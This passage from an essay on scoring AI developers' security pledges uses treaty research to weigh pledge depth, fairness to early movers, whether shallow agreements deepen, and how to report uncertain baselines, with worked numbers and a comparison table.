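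A company's leaders may also make a pledge like A to put pressure on their successors, as some governments do when they join treaties. For example, a safety-minded chief executive who expects to lose an argument with investors in two years has reason to make a firm promise now, even if it requires nothing of the company while she is in charge. Such a pledge should be measured against what her successor would have done without it.

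However, a shallow pledge can make 50 look respectable. Tingley and Tomz found that pledging too little reduced public support for more aggressive climate policies. If A prevents a 30 percent chance of falling 20 points but also removes a 30 percent chance of rising 20 points, its benefits and harms cancel out. Calling A worthless would still be wrong, but so would giving it a high score that a reader could mistake for good protection.

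### Developers that improved early

Depth scores seem unfair to companies that acted before anyone asked. If a company whose protection is already at 75 firmly pledges to reach 80, its pledge has a depth of 5 points, while a firm pledge to go from 30 to 60 has a depth of 30. Yet at 60, the second company would still be less secure than the first was before it pledged anything.

The remaining points may also be the hardest to gain. According to Meyer, for example, the United States had already made its cheapest emissions cuts by the time of the acid rain talks. Locking a server room may raise a developer's score from 30 to 35 in a week, while getting from 75 to 80 could require redesigning the computers it trains models on.

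Dividing by the points still available corrects for some of this. The early mover scores 5/25, or 0.2, and the laggard 30/70, or 0.43, a much smaller gap than between 5 points and 30. But the correction can go too far near the top of the scale, where a company that moves from 95 to 98 scores 0.6, the same as pledge C. A scorer who cares about effort would do better to estimate it directly, for example in staff or money, than to infer it from a formula.

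Most of the unfairness comes from treating the depth of a pledge as a grade for the company. The early mover does well on adequacy, since its current protection is already above the line of 70, while the laggard would still be 10 points short after fulfilling its pledge. The early mover may also deserve credit for an earlier pledge. If it promised in 2023 to raise its protection from 40 to 75 and then did so, the scorer should record a depth of 35 for that pledge and 5 for the new one, for a total of 40, which is more than the laggard promises. If the company improved without any promise, the scorer should credit that in a record of its conduct, because no commitment caused the improvement.

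The bad incentive described in the objection is real. If scorers always measure from the protection in place on the day of the pledge, a company can raise its score by delaying an improvement and then pledging to make it. CFC producers may have responded to a similar incentive when they increased production before the Montreal Protocol. Scorers can weaken this incentive by choosing a baseline date before the company began drafting the pledge.

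### Whether shallow agreements deepen

Some people who accept that A asks for little would still give it a good score, because they expect it to lead to something better. Downs calls scholars who take this view of treaties transformationalists. They recommend starting with almost every state as a member, few specific targets, near-unanimous decisions and no coercion. They expect that as members meet and exchange information, they will come to want deeper cooperation than they would have accepted at first. They think strong enforcement would hinder this by keeping some states out and making the rest defensive.

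The Montreal Protocol, the European Union and the world trade system all became deeper over time. In AI, the non-binding Seoul commitments came first, then California's binding law, then compulsory audits in Illinois. These examples show that shallow agreements can lead to deeper commitments.

Agreements that deepened over time are weaker evidence for starting soft. The European Union and the trade system strengthened their enforcement as they deepened, which the transformationalists' advice would have ruled out. New technology can also change what states want without much discussion. In Downs's example, the commission on pollution from land around the North Sea banned oil-based drilling fluids after companies had developed water-based ones. AI pledges may deepen for the same reason if safeguards get cheaper, whether or not anyone made a shallow pledge first.

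Downs's rough comparison of 21 environmental agreements also counts against starting with a soft agreement. Those that began small and well enforced ended up deeper than the soft, inclusive ones, nearly a third of which appeared to have achieved nothing. AI frameworks, too, have been weakened as well as strengthened. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause when keeping it looked likely to become expensive.

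Waiting also has a price, which is easy to overlook when a shallow agreement eventually succeeds. Imagine ten developers, all at 50. All ten could sign pledge A now, with probability *p* that they tighten it to 80 after two years. Or four of them could sign C at once. Over five years, the shallow start yields an expected

10 × 30 × 3 × *p* = 900*p* point-years

of extra protection, and the deep start yields 4 × 30 × 5 = 600. The shallow start is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If three more developers join C after two years, the deep start yields 870, and *p* has to be about 97 percent.

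The calculation leaves out A's value in preventing cutbacks and gives every developer's protection equal weight. If thieves can steal a similar model from the least secure company, excellent safeguards at four others may achieve very little. Downs makes the same concession about treaties. He argues that a land-mine ban helps the countries that sign it even if others refuse, but that developing states would gain little by agreeing among themselves not to research missile defence. The argument for a broad, shallow start is therefore strongest where the most dangerous developers would refuse a deep pledge but might be persuaded later.

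None of this justifies giving A credit today for depth it might acquire later. If its text required the level to rise to 80 in 2029, the scorer could count the increase from that date. A promise to review the level in 2029 is worth noting, but it doesn't guarantee any added depth.

### Reporting an uncertain baseline

Scoring depth requires a baseline, which is how secure a developer would be in two years' time without its pledge, and this can only be guessed. That is the most practical objection to scoring depth, but leaving depth out doesn't avoid the problem. Readers will take a high mark for A as a sign that the pledge makes models safer, and whether it does depends on the same baseline. It is better to publish the guess, with a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

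In the example, the developer's past budgets and its rivals' conduct might suggest that protection would end up between 30 and 60 without a pledge. The table shows the depth of each pledge, in points, measured against both ends of that range and against today's level. B has two rows because its wording could mean anything from 55 to 80.

| Pledge | Form | Depth if protection would fall to 30 | If it would stay at 50 | If it would rise to 60 | Compared with the adequacy line of 70 |
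|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 below |
| B, read as 80 | 0.3 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 above |
| B, read as 55 | 0.3 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 15 below |
| C | 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 above |
| D, read as 50 | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 below |

A scorer can rank some of the pledges by depth without knowing which baseline is right. All four come from one company with one baseline, so the scorer should compare them down each column. C is at least 20 points deeper than A on every baseline in the range. B is at least as deep as A on every baseline, even though their ranges overlap, at 0 to 20 for A and 0 to 50 for B. If pledges come from different companies, each with its own uncertain baseline, the scorer shouldn't rank them by depth when their ranges overlap.

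The range also shows which missing fact matters most. The OECD recommends measuring how much the uncertainty in a score would shrink if one source of it were removed. B's depth could be anywhere from 0 to 50. If the company proved that its protection would have stayed at 50, the range would narrow to 25 points, from 5 to 30. If it clarified that "towards 80" means 80, the range would narrow to 30 points, from 20 to 50. Evidence about the baseline would help slightly more than clearer wording, though the company could clarify the wording immediately.

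Scorers should report expected depth, such as the 6 points for A, only when they have some basis for the probabilities, like a record of how often similar companies have cut their safeguards. Otherwise a single figure looks more certain than it is. The adequacy line may also need to be a range. If experts disagree about whether the lowest acceptable level is 60 or 85, C is adequate on only some views, while A falls short on all of them.

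A published entry for pledge A could then be short: "This pledge is firm and enforceable (0.9). It requires no improvement on today's protection, but it prevents a loss of up to 20 points if the company would otherwise have cut back. It leaves protection 20 points below the level experts consider acceptable."
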